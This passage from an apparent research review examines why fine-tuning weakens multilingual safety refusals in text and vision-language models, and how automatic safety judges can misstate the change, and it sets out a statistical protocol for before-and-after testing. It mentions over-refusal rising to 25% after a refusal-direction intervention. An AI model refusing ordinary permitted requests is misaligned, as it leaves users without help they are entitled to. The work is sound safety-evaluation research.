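Adding the refusal direction back to the tuned model cut the share of Korean answers that were flagged from 21.2% to 1.2% on a subset of 80 requests. It also brought over-refusal to 25%, so its effect was not limited to harmful requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues caution that none of these measurements establishes a mechanism.

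### Layers that handle particular languages

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, looked for the layers in which vision-language models process different languages differently. They then trained only those layers. Their method, PLAST, has four steps:

1. Run the same image-question pairs through the model in several languages. The researchers used 100 pairs.
2. In each layer, record the share of neurons that are active for each language. A neuron here is one unit of the layer's feed-forward network, and it counts as active if its gate value is above zero.
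3. Keep the layers before the point where the neurons active for other languages overlap most with those active for English. Among these, select the layers where the share of active neurons varies most between languages.
4. Train all the weights in the selected layers to translate questions into English, with the image present.

The measure of variation in step 3 is the mean squared deviation:

MSD = average over languages of (R − μ)²

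R is the share of active neurons for one language, and μ is the average share across languages. If the shares for three languages are 30%, 40% and 50%, the MSD is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. If all three are 40%, the MSD is zero, even if each language activates different neurons. The MSD can therefore miss some language-specific layers.

For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the method selected the first five of 32 layers, which hold 15.6% of the backbone's parameters. These are the accuracy scores, in percent, on two multiple-choice benchmarks about images:

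| Language | MMMB, before and after | MMBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 41.7 → 46.7 | 34.6 → 44.4 |
| Turkish | 43.1 → 50.1 | 42.4 → 51.9 |
| Russian | 55.1 → 59.4 | 54.8 → 58.4 |
| Portuguese | 59.2 → 57.1 | 61.1 → 62.3 |
| Chinese | 57.7 → 56.8 | 58.1 → 59.4 |
| English | 66.2 → 65.1 | 64.7 → 64.2 |
| Average | 53.8 → 55.8 | 52.6 → 56.8 |

Scores rose most in the languages where they had been lowest. They fell slightly on MMMB in Portuguese and Chinese, although both languages were in the training data, and fell slightly on both tests in English.

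The best evidence for the role of layers comes from varying which ones are trained. Accuracy was highest when training the first five layers, and lower with fewer layers, more layers, or randomly chosen ones. Applying LoRA to all layers at rank 512 gave averages of 53.2% on MMMB and 52.3% on MMBench, slightly below the original model's. Training every layer on translated visual instructions gave 54.2% and 54.0%, but the type and amount of data also differed.

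Findings about which layers handle specific languages are more mixed for text models. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found language-specific information in Llama 3.1 8B concentrated in layers 16 to 32, the later half. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found the most language-specific neurons for Finnish and English in the first few and last few layers, with almost none in the middle. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found more language-specific neurons, mainly near the input, after translation training on Indian languages.

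These results are compatible if, as Fan and colleagues propose, early layers interpret the language of the question, middle layers solve the task and late layers produce the language of the answer. Their multiple-choice tests mostly measure comprehension, which would explain why training early layers was enough. If so, a model that answers a Swahili question in English could be failing in its late layers, which PLAST does not train.

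Changing a model's language-specific neurons does not necessarily improve it. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) altered the activations of such neurons in text models without training, and accuracy in low-resource languages rose by less than one point. PLAST uses these neurons to choose layers but changes all the weights in those layers, so its gains may have little to do with the neurons themselves.

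### Safety signals in several layers

Refusals may also depend on different layers in different languages. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on text models with 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages. They strengthened one layer at a time, then weakened it, and counted the safe answers each time. A larger difference between the two counts meant that the layer was more sensitive.

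In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 was sensitive in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. In Qwen3-8B, layer 19 had the highest total across languages. The next most important layers were 14 and 13 for English but 29 and 27 for Korean. An update that mostly disturbed the late layers could therefore weaken Korean refusals more than English ones.

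The researchers used these layers to filter fine-tuning data. For each candidate example, they measured whether its activations lay closer to those of known unsafe answers or known safe ones:

score in one layer = similarity to unsafe answers − similarity to safe answers

For each example, they added the shared layer's score to the average score of the layers specific to its language, then trained on the 20% of examples with the lowest totals. The table compares this filter with an earlier one that uses a single layer. Each figure is the number of harmful answers after training on the filtered examples, as a percentage of the number after training on randomly chosen examples.

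| Text model | Single-layer filter | Multi-layer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9% | 41.1% |

The multi-layer filter did better on three of the four models, which suggests that the additional layers contain useful information about safety. In a further comparison, using only the shared layer worked well in several tests on Llama 3.1 8B but was less reliable on the Qwen models.

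None of this shows that fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing those layers. In the sensitivity test, changing a layer's strength can also damage the model's Korean in general, which could itself change the count of safe answers. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training the same model on the same harmless data with the Korean-sensitive layers frozen, then checking whether it still refuses harmful requests in Korean.

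Results from Tiny Aya are weak evidence in the same direction. Nikkumbh and colleagues ranked 612 internal components by their importance for refusals. Of the top 200 for Korean, 156 stayed there after harmless training, the fewest of the four languages tested. Korean was also lowest for the top 100 and top 300, but not for the top 50 or top 400. The analysis covered only one training run.

Vision-language models also seem to rely on their middle layers for safety. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) gave models a safety instruction and compared the cases where they answered with those where they abstained. The two groups separated clearly along the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL, less clearly in LLaVA-v1.6 and hardly at all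 in Phi-3-Vision. These experiments did not compare languages, so they can't show whether a vision-language model uses the same layers to refuse in Swahili as in English.

### Learning the answer format

Some apparent transfer between languages has little to do with language. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to train seven text models on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 questions in each of three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

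Across all the models, languages related to Arabic gained 8.2 points less than unrelated ones, after an adjustment for starting accuracy. The related languages should have gained more if the models had learned something about Arabic grammar or vocabulary. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 44 points in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, which are related to Arabic, and 33 in French and 32 in Korean, which are not.

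The researchers then tried the original models again without training but let them reason in writing before answering. These are the average scores over the six languages, in percent:

| Text model | Original | After Arabic training | Original with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
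| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 79.5 |

Reasoning helped the two GPT-OSS models about as much as training did, or more. They evidently understood the six languages better than their first scores suggested but had trouble answering immediately with just a digit. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the Arabic training mainly taught the format of the task.

The case is strong for the GPT-OSS models, but it may not generalise. Every test prompt began with the same Arabic instruction, so the models may also have learned to follow that instruction. Training and reasoning also sometimes had different effects. In Maltese, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points, while training lowered it by 2.

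If the marketplace's model answers more Swahili questions correctly after English training, it may have learned only how to phrase a short product answer. The team can check by giving the original model a few worked examples in the prompt. If that produces most of the gain, learning the format probably explains the improvement.

The format of the training examples can also do harm. Nikkumbh and colleagues removed refusals from their harmless training data, so every example trained Tiny Aya to answer. This could weaken refusals in any language, but it does not explain why flagged answers rose so much more in Korean than in English.

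### Forgetting and the amount of data

In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) studied when text models lose the ability to translate in directions missing from their training data. They fine-tuned models with 0.2 to 8 billion parameters on translation to and from English.

One experiment varied only the amount of data. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores on untrained translation directions barely changed. With 120,000, forgetting began, especially when translating into an untrained language. With 1.2 million, it was severe. Smaller models forgot more than larger ones of the same family. LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting compared with full fine-tuning, although earlier evidence showed that it does. Liu and Niehues suggest that the difference between the two methods is smaller for translation because their models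 could already translate well, so training had less to change.

The marketplace's few thousand examples are below the smallest of these amounts, which is mildly reassuring about its model's Swahili. But the amount of data does not explain everything. Llama 3 8B had trouble after training on only 117,000 sentence pairs in total, when the test combined two trained languages in a new way, such as German to Czech:

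| Llama 3 8B on new combinations | Output in the right language | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.1% | 63.8 |
| After training, with instructions in English | 22.1% | 57.2 |
| After training, with instructions in the target language | 82.0% | 70.9 |

Every German sentence in the training data had an English translation, so the model had learned to respond to German in English. Most of the problem disappeared when both training and testing used instructions in the target language, so the model could still use Czech. Instructions in Swahili might likewise help a model that has learned to respond to photos in English, but this is untested with images.

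The results of another repair link forgetting to representations shared across languages. Liu and Niehues added a training term that pulls the activations of a sentence and its translation closer together. In the smallest model, this turned a 7.5-point loss on new combinations of trained languages into a gain. But it did not stop the models built only for translation from forgetting how to translate into untrained languages.

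Fine-tuning seems to damage refusals more easily than it damages translation. Hawkins and colleagues changed compliance substantially by fine-tuning on only 1,000 harmless examples, so an amount of data too small to harm a model's Swahili may still weaken its refusals.

### Random updates of the same size

Perhaps any change to the weights weakens refusals, whatever the training data contain. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this by replacing Tiny Aya's LoRA update with random updates that were equally large in every part of the model. They also scaled the real update down, without further training. These are the results for one training run, compared with the original model:

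| Update | Flagged Korean answers, in points | Flagged English answers, in points | Task score (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, first draw | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.02 |
| Random, second draw | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.04 |
| Quarter of the real update | +3.8 | −1.4 | −0.08 |
| Half | +5.5 | −1.4 | −0.24 |
| Three quarters | +9.3 | +1.0 | −0.32 |
| Full | +14.1 | 0.0 | −0.38 |

The random updates left Korean answers essentially unchanged, so the size of the weight change alone cannot explain the rise in flagged answers. The rise depends on the particular changes that training made.

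The random updates don't rule out general damage as the cause, because they didn't damage the model. Its task score stayed level, whereas the full update lowered it by 0.38. A stricter control would be to damage the model at random until its task score fell by the same amount, and then test its Korean refusals.

The quarter-strength update comes closer to separating weaker refusals from lost ability. Over three training runs, it raised the share of Korean answers flagged by the guard model by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.6), with no detected fall in the task score. But the guard model may also flag answers because their style has changed. When the researchers subtracted the change in flagged answers to harmless Korean prompts, the rise was 3.2 points (interval −0.2 to 6.9), so it could be due to chance.

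This control doesn't rule out any of the five explanations, because each concerns what the model learns or loses, not how far its weights move. The results also show that scaling down a LoRA update is a limited repair for the marketplace team, since at half strength, flagged Korean answers had still risen by 5.5 points.

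## Can automatic judges measure the change in every language?

Automatic judges can detect that a model has become less safe, but no judge tested so far reliably measures the size of the change in every language. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes as well as what it will say, so a judge may make more mistakes on the new answers than on the old ones. For example, the guard model that labelled Tiny Aya's answers overstated the rise in unsafe Korean answers.

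### Four ways to score an answer

Studies of safety across languages score answers in four main ways:

- A guard model reads the answer in its original language. Nikkumbh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard in this way for Tiny Aya.
- A general-purpose model follows written instructions for judging. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5, and *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers in 12 Indic languages as safe, unsafe, refusals or ambiguous.
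- A translation model turns the answer into English, and an English judge scores the translation. This is called back-translation.
- Native speakers read the answers. Few projects can afford this for every answer, so they usually read a sample to check an automatic judge.

Back-translation lets researchers use a judge they trust only in English. Hawkins and colleagues translated answers into English with NLLB-200, an open translation model, and scored them with a classifier built on Mistral-7B. They expected translation errors to matter little, because even a rough translation usually shows whether a model complied. Native linguists reviewed 100 translations per language and found 91% to 99% accurate in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog.

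The argument works for a plain refusal or a clear list of instructions. It is weaker for a garbled answer, which a translation model may turn into fluent English. The review also gives only one accuracy figure per language, so it can't show whether translations were equally good before and after fine-tuning.

Some answers are hard for both people and automatic judges to classify. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices, in which native speakers checked an automatic judge's verdicts on two text models in ten languages. In languages including Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Korean and Japanese, they tended to refuse indirectly, since a flat refusal would seem impolite. A judge that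 mainly recognises English-style refusals could misclassify both kinds of answer. The institutes concluded that people still need to check automatic verdicts, although their own annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

### How a steady harm rate can seem to double

A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful answers and it flags harmless ones. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (the detection rate), and f the share of harmless answers that it flags (the false-flag rate). Then

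Measured rate = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose p is 5% and s is 90%, and fine-tuning changes neither. If f rises from 1% to 6% because the model now writes in a different style, the measured rate almost doubles, from 5.45% to 10.2%, although the model's output is no more harmful than before.

The measured rate can also stay almost the same when p changes. If p doubles from 5% to 10% while s falls from 90% to 45% and f stays at 1%, the measured rate remains at about 5.4%.

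Good average agreement with human readers doesn't rule out such errors. In the first example, the judge labels 98.6% of answers correctly before training and 93.8% after, an average of 96%. Agreement can also be high just because harm is rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe is right 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found agreement inflated in this way between judges that gave nearly every answer the same label.

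Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A perfect judge has a kappa of 1, and the judge that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0. *IndicSafe* reports a kappa of about 0.64 from a bilingual check of 5% of its answers. The 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* lists weaker results, including an average of about 0.3 for consistency across languages and low agreement with people in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. But kappa is also a single number, so it can't show whether a judge's errors changed when the model did.

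Writing 1 for before training and 2 for after, the change in the measured rate splits into three parts:

Change = (p₂ − p₁)(s₂ − f₂) + p₁(s₂ − s₁) + (1 − p₁)(f₂ − f₁)

The first part comes from a change in harm, and the other two come from changes in the judge's errors. When p₁ is 5%, a change in the false-flag rate affects the measured change 19 times as much as an equal change in the detection rate.

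If a team knows s and f, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, estimating s and f from answers that people have labelled. Those answers have to come from the model being scored. If the team in the first example corrected the later score with the earlier false-flag rate of 1%, it would get 10.3%, which is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected 10.2%.

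*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' real answers to biology exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The value of s − f, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better one lower, with high confidence. Fine-tuning also produces a different model, so a reliable correction needs human labels for answers from before and after fine-tuning, in each language.

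### What Korean readers found

Nikkumbh and colleagues checked how much of the rise in flagged Korean answers after harmless fine-tuning was due to their guard's errors. They first labelled 120 answers, 30 in each of four languages, without seeing the guard's verdicts, and required the guard to agree with 80% of their labels. It passed in English (kappa 0.87) and Chinese (0.80), just passed in Korean with 24 of 30 (0.60), and failed in Swahili (0.49). Nobody on the team reads Swahili, so those labels relied on an English translation, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

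Using a different guard would not have solved the problem. None of three other judges reached the 80% bar in Korean, although two just passed it in Swahili, matching 22 of 27 usable labels. With so few labels this could be luck, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also found that the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another. A judge's score on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well it judged safety either.

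Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. These are the estimated rises in unsafe answers for one training run:

| Who judged | Rise in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 14.1 | 10.7 to 16.8 |
| Outside reader A | 6.0 | 2.9 to 8.9 |
| Outside reader B | 10.4 | 4.3 to 16.2 |
| Outside reader C | 9.6 | 5.2 to 13.9 |

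One of the paper's authors had read Korean answers earlier and detected no rise in unsafe ones, although the number they marked unsafe rose after training from 1 to 5 on a set of 94 prompts and from 5 to 11 on a set of 145. These readings are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The author also knew which result the team expected and could often guess from an answer's length which model had written it.

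The readings show the guard's false-flag rate rising, much as in the invented example. This table counts the answers that a reader considered safe but the guard flagged:

| Reader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Author, first set | 1 of 97 (1.0%) | 6 of 89 (6.7%) |
| Author, second set | 3 of 148 (2.0%) | 9 of 135 (6.7%) |
| Outside reader B | 3 of 124 (2.4%) | 8 of 98 (8.2%) |
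| Outside reader C | 6 of 138 (4.3%) | 17 of 111 (15.3%) |

The author's first set was a random sample. Readers B and C got every prompt on which the guard's verdict had changed but only some of the others, so their rows probably exaggerate the increase.

The guard's detection rate may have changed as well. Of the answers that reader B considered unsafe, it flagged 9 of 26 from before training and 45 of 52 from after, although the choice of prompts also affects these figures. Reader A and the guard agreed on 91% of answers overall, but this figure hides a drop from 96% on answers from before training to 87% on those from after.

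On 40 English prompts, readers B and C both marked slightly fewer answers unsafe after training than before, so they were not simply judging the tuned model more harshly. But human readers can disagree widely. The author marked 57 of 100 Korean answers from Granite, the IBM model, as unsafe, while the three outside readers each marked between 20 and 29 of the same answers.

### Subtracting the change on harmless prompts

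A team without native readers can give the judge the model's answers to harmless prompts from before and after training. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that the guard flagged 5.6% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to such prompts before training and 11.1% after, a rise of 5.5 points. Subtracting those 5.5 points from the rise on harmful requests, which averaged 12.7 points over three training runs, leaves 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4).

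The subtraction is only valid under three assumptions:

- Every additional flag on a harmless prompt is a mistake. The prompts were worded to look dangerous, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them, perhaps sometimes in a harmful way. Nobody read these answers.
- The false-flag rate rises equally for both kinds of prompt. Answers to harmful requests may cover different subjects or have a different style.
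- The detection rate stays the same. The readings by B and C suggest that it may have risen.

The Chinese results show that the corrected figure does not measure harm. Flags rose by 4.4 points on harmful requests and by 7.5 on harmless ones, so subtracting the second from the first would suggest that the model became safer in Chinese, but its refusal rate fell by 8.1 points. The 7.2 points for Korean are better treated as a rough indication of how much of the rise might remain.

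The check can still detect a problem with the judge. When the researchers trained Tiny Aya to summarise news, flags on harmless Korean prompts did not change on average, while flags on harmful requests rose by 4.5 points. That rise is therefore unlikely to be due to the judge flagging the tuned model's Korean answers more often in general. For Granite, flags on harmless Korean prompts rose by 13.1 points, which casts more doubt on its 21.1-point rise on harmful requests.

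Comparing the change in another language with the change in English also cancels errors that are the same in both. The rise in flags on harmless prompts was only 1.7 points larger in Korean than in English, a difference that could be due to chance. So the effect of the tuned model's style on the judge does not readily explain why Korean changed so much more than English.

### Why 93% agreement is not enough

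Shi and colleagues ran a larger check of the judges for Lingua-SafetyBench, their benchmark of harmful image-text pairs. People labelled 3,840 answers from three vision-language models in ten languages. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 93.4% of the answers, and Qwen-Guard's on 92.6%. GPT-5's agreement was highest in English (95.8%) and lowest in Finnish (91.4%). The researchers deliberately included long answers, mixed languages and different styles of refusal in the sample, which makes the result more convincing.

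The check supports the benchmark's broad comparisons between models. It doesn't show that either judge can measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers didn't compare any model before and after fine-tuning. The published agreement rates also don't separate missed harm from false flags. An error rate of about 7% could hide a change of several points if, for example, the judge mostly raised false flags before training and mostly missed harm after it.

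Even without fine-tuning, the two judges sometimes disagreed about a model. These are the unsafe-answer rates they gave Gemma-3 in English and Chinese:

| Where the harm lies | GPT-5 as judge | Qwen-Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| In the text | 36.4% | 32.9% |

GPT-5's ratings indicated that harmful text was clearly more dangerous than harmful pictures, while Qwen-Guard's indicated that the two were about equal. Gemma-3 was not among the three models in the human check, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

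*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also used a second judge, Llama-Guard, to test a method for making models safer. The main judge's verdicts matched people's on more than 92% of 1,280 answers, averaged over ten languages. The new method also had lower unsafe-answer rates than a rival method in every comparison using Llama-Guard, though in one case by only 0.04 points. A second judge can reveal one judge's quirks, but both may still make the same mistakes on a tuned model's answers.

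### Judges that can see the picture

The marketplace's customers send photos, and a judge may need to see a photo to know whether an answer is harmful. Most tests of multilingual judges have not included images. M-RewardBench tests judges on text alone in 23 languages, while VL-RewardBench uses images with text only in English. Both test whether a judge can choose the better of two answers, a common way to evaluate the reward models used in training other models.

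*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in MM-JudgeBench, which has more than 60,000 pairs of answers in 25 languages. In one example, the judge is given a photo of a dog tied to a bench and two answers. One describes the photo correctly, and the other adds an inscription that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer in English but the incorrect one in French.

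The researchers tested 22 vision-language models as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of them on the part of the benchmark based on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | English | Korean | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
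| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language, while most of the models did worst in Kazakh, the only language the researchers class as low-resource. Many judges also changed their choice when the two answers swapped places. The InternVL-3.5 models' accuracy differed between the two orders by an average of 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages.

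Translation quality also affected the scores. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when the researchers replaced their translations with those of the weakest translator they tried. They translated from English into other languages, the reverse of back-translation, and the task was not about safety, but the result is still a reason to check how much translation errors affect a judge before relying on back-translated answers.

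Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to be a better judge, using a separate multilingual set of more than 100,000 pairs. They trained it to name the better answer without giving reasons. Its accuracy was 14% higher than the original model's when the original was asked for a direct choice, and 10% higher when the original was asked to explain its choice. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, so the tuned judge's average accuracy could be about 72% or about 68%. Either figure would be a substantial improvement, but still below GPT-5's 81.3%.

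They report the gain only as an overall figure, so Kazakh may have gained less than English. The 25 languages don't include Swahili. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a judge can label a single answer as harmful, or whether its errors stay the same after the model it judges is fine-tuned. The marketplace team would still need Swahili speakers to check such a judge on answers from both versions of its model.

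## How should a before-and-after test be designed?

A before-and-after test gives the same prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one, then compares their answers to each prompt. A small team can do this carefully. Nikkumbh and colleagues did all the training for their main experiment on one laptop, at about 78 minutes for 1,800 examples, and spent $39.60 on rented processors for the rest. One outside reader marked 640 answers in at most 101 minutes. Their model was small and took only text, so a vision-language model will need more computing. Even so, the marketplace team may find it harder to recruit Swahili speakers than to pay for processors.

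### A protocol for a small team

| What the team does | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uses the same prompts in every language and has speakers check them | Easier or mistranslated prompts that look like a difference between languages |
| Tests English, Swahili and a few other untrained languages | A change that an English test would miss |
| Includes harmful and harmless prompts | Mistaking a general change in how the model answers, or in how the judge reads its style, for a change in safety |
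| Sends each request as plain text, with a black image, with a product photo, and with the harmful words inside a picture | A change that appears only with images, or a misread picture that looks like safety |
| Runs the original model again with identical settings | Effects of software, precision or decoding |
| Trains at least three times with different random seeds | A result peculiar to one training run |
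| Has speakers read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them | Errors by the automatic judge |

Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate and asked native speakers to rewrite the prompts where necessary. Malik and colleagues collected several candidate translations from language models, translated them back into English to check the meaning, and passed the best ones to native or proficient speakers. They also checked that the software had drawn each script correctly in pictures containing text. Established benchmarks also need checking. Nikkumbh and colleagues sampled 20 prompts from theirs and found one Korean and one Chinese translation that had drifted in meaning. The model receives the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, so a bad translation doesn't create a change by itself, but it can hide one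 or make languages such as Swahili and English hard to compare.

Comparing image conditions helps to show what triggers a change. If unsafe answers rise with a product photo but not with a black image, the change depends on what the image shows, not just on the presence of an image. This is plausible for the marketplace, whose training examples all contain product photos.

The test should run the original model again with the same software, instructions, answer limit and numerical precision as the tuned one. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that loading the original Tiny Aya in one compressed 4-bit format raised the share of flagged answers by 2.9 percentage points. A team that compared a compressed tuned model with an uncompressed original could mistake that increase for an effect of training. With LoRA, the simplest safeguard is to run both versions in the same program and switch the added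 matrices on and off.

Researchers disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) favours a temperature of 0 for safety-critical uses. On average, 7.8% of its prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at 0, compared with 19.4% at 1.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between prompts. He suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt. In his example, using two answers instead of one cut the variance by a third, and using four cut it by half. For the marketplace, it makes most sense to test at the temperature customers will get.

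Before looking at the tuned model, the team can run the original model twice and compare the two sets of answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a change after fine-tuning has to be clearly larger than that noise to count as an effect of the tuning.

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team should test them with this setting both on and off. In a text-only experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tested with reasoning on and later switched it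 off to save money could release a model with a change in behaviour that its test had missed.

The team could also train a copy of the model on the same questions in several languages, to separate the effect of English from the effect of the product questions.

### An invented example with 300 prompts

Suppose the team tests one tuned model on 300 harmful prompts, each in English and Swahili. All the figures in this example are invented.

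| Language | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Turned unsafe | Turned safe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 18 (6%) | 48 (16%) | 36 | 6 | +10 points |
| English | 21 (7%) | 24 (8%) | 12 | 9 | +1 point |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose verdict changed. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each of these would be as likely to turn safe as unsafe. In Swahili, 42 verdicts changed, split 36 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in a million. In English, 21 changed, split 12 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 66% of the time. The team therefore has strong evidence of a change in Swahili but no evidence of one in English.

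The test doesn't give the size of the change, so the team also needs an interval. Let b be the number of prompts that turned unsafe, c the number that turned safe, and n the total:

Change = (b − c) / n

Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

An approximate 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Swahili, the standard error is √39/300, or 2.1 points, and the interval runs from 5.9 to 14.1 points. For English, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from −2.0 to 4.0 points.

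The English test can't rule out a rise of 4 percentage points, which would be more than half the original rate of 7%, so it doesn't show that nothing changed. When a test detects no change, Kaplan recommends stating the largest change it can't rule out.

Miller recommends comparing answers prompt by prompt because some prompts are hard for both versions of a model, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the team treated the before and after answers as coming from unrelated sets of prompts, the Swahili interval would be wider, from 5.1 to 14.9 points.

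### Resampling whole prompt families

The Swahili change relative to English is 10 − 1 = 9 points. If the estimated changes in the two languages were independent, the standard error of this difference would be √(2.08² + 1.53²), or about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from 3.9 to 14.1 points.

But the Swahili and English results are not independent, because each Swahili prompt has an English counterpart. Suppose 10 prompts turned unsafe in both languages, 4 turned safe in both, and none turned unsafe in one language and safe in the other. For those 14 prompts, the Swahili and English changes cancel out. Calculating the difference within each pair narrows the interval to between 5.3 and 12.7 points.

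A method called the bootstrap takes care of such links without a special formula:

1. Group each prompt with all its translations, image versions and answers. This is a prompt family.
2. Draw 300 families at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the Swahili change minus the English change for this draw.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

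Nikkumbh and colleagues used 5,000 draws. The method also works with several answers per prompt, whereas McNemar's test requires one verdict per prompt before fine-tuning and one after.

Ignoring families widened the interval in this example, but it narrows the interval for an average over languages. Miller examined MGSM, a benchmark with 250 maths problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 translated questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations gave 1.62. The 2,500 questions were therefore as informative as about 700 independent ones. Translating a prompt into more languages helps the team learn about those languages, but it adds less precision to the average than writing new prompts would.

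*evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind. The team should first test whatever software it uses on a case with a known answer, such as the invented figures above. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that a bootstrap error made one evaluation tool return a p-value of about 0.5 for any nonzero effect.

### Why one training run is not enough

Bootstrapping over prompts measures only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Results also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the examples. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this variation, and measuring it requires more training runs with different seeds.

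Results can vary a lot between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after the same training on the same data. In the Tiny Aya experiment, flagged Korean answers rose by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points in three runs. A standard interval based only on these three numbers runs from about 7.5 to 17.9 points, slightly wider than the published interval over prompts (8.9 to 16.7).

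Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that accuracy was even less stable. They fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to raise the scores. They then trained one Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same Greek test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. Some behaviour was much steadier, as all three models reasoned in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

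They also estimate how many runs a team would need to compare two training methods:

Runs per method ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

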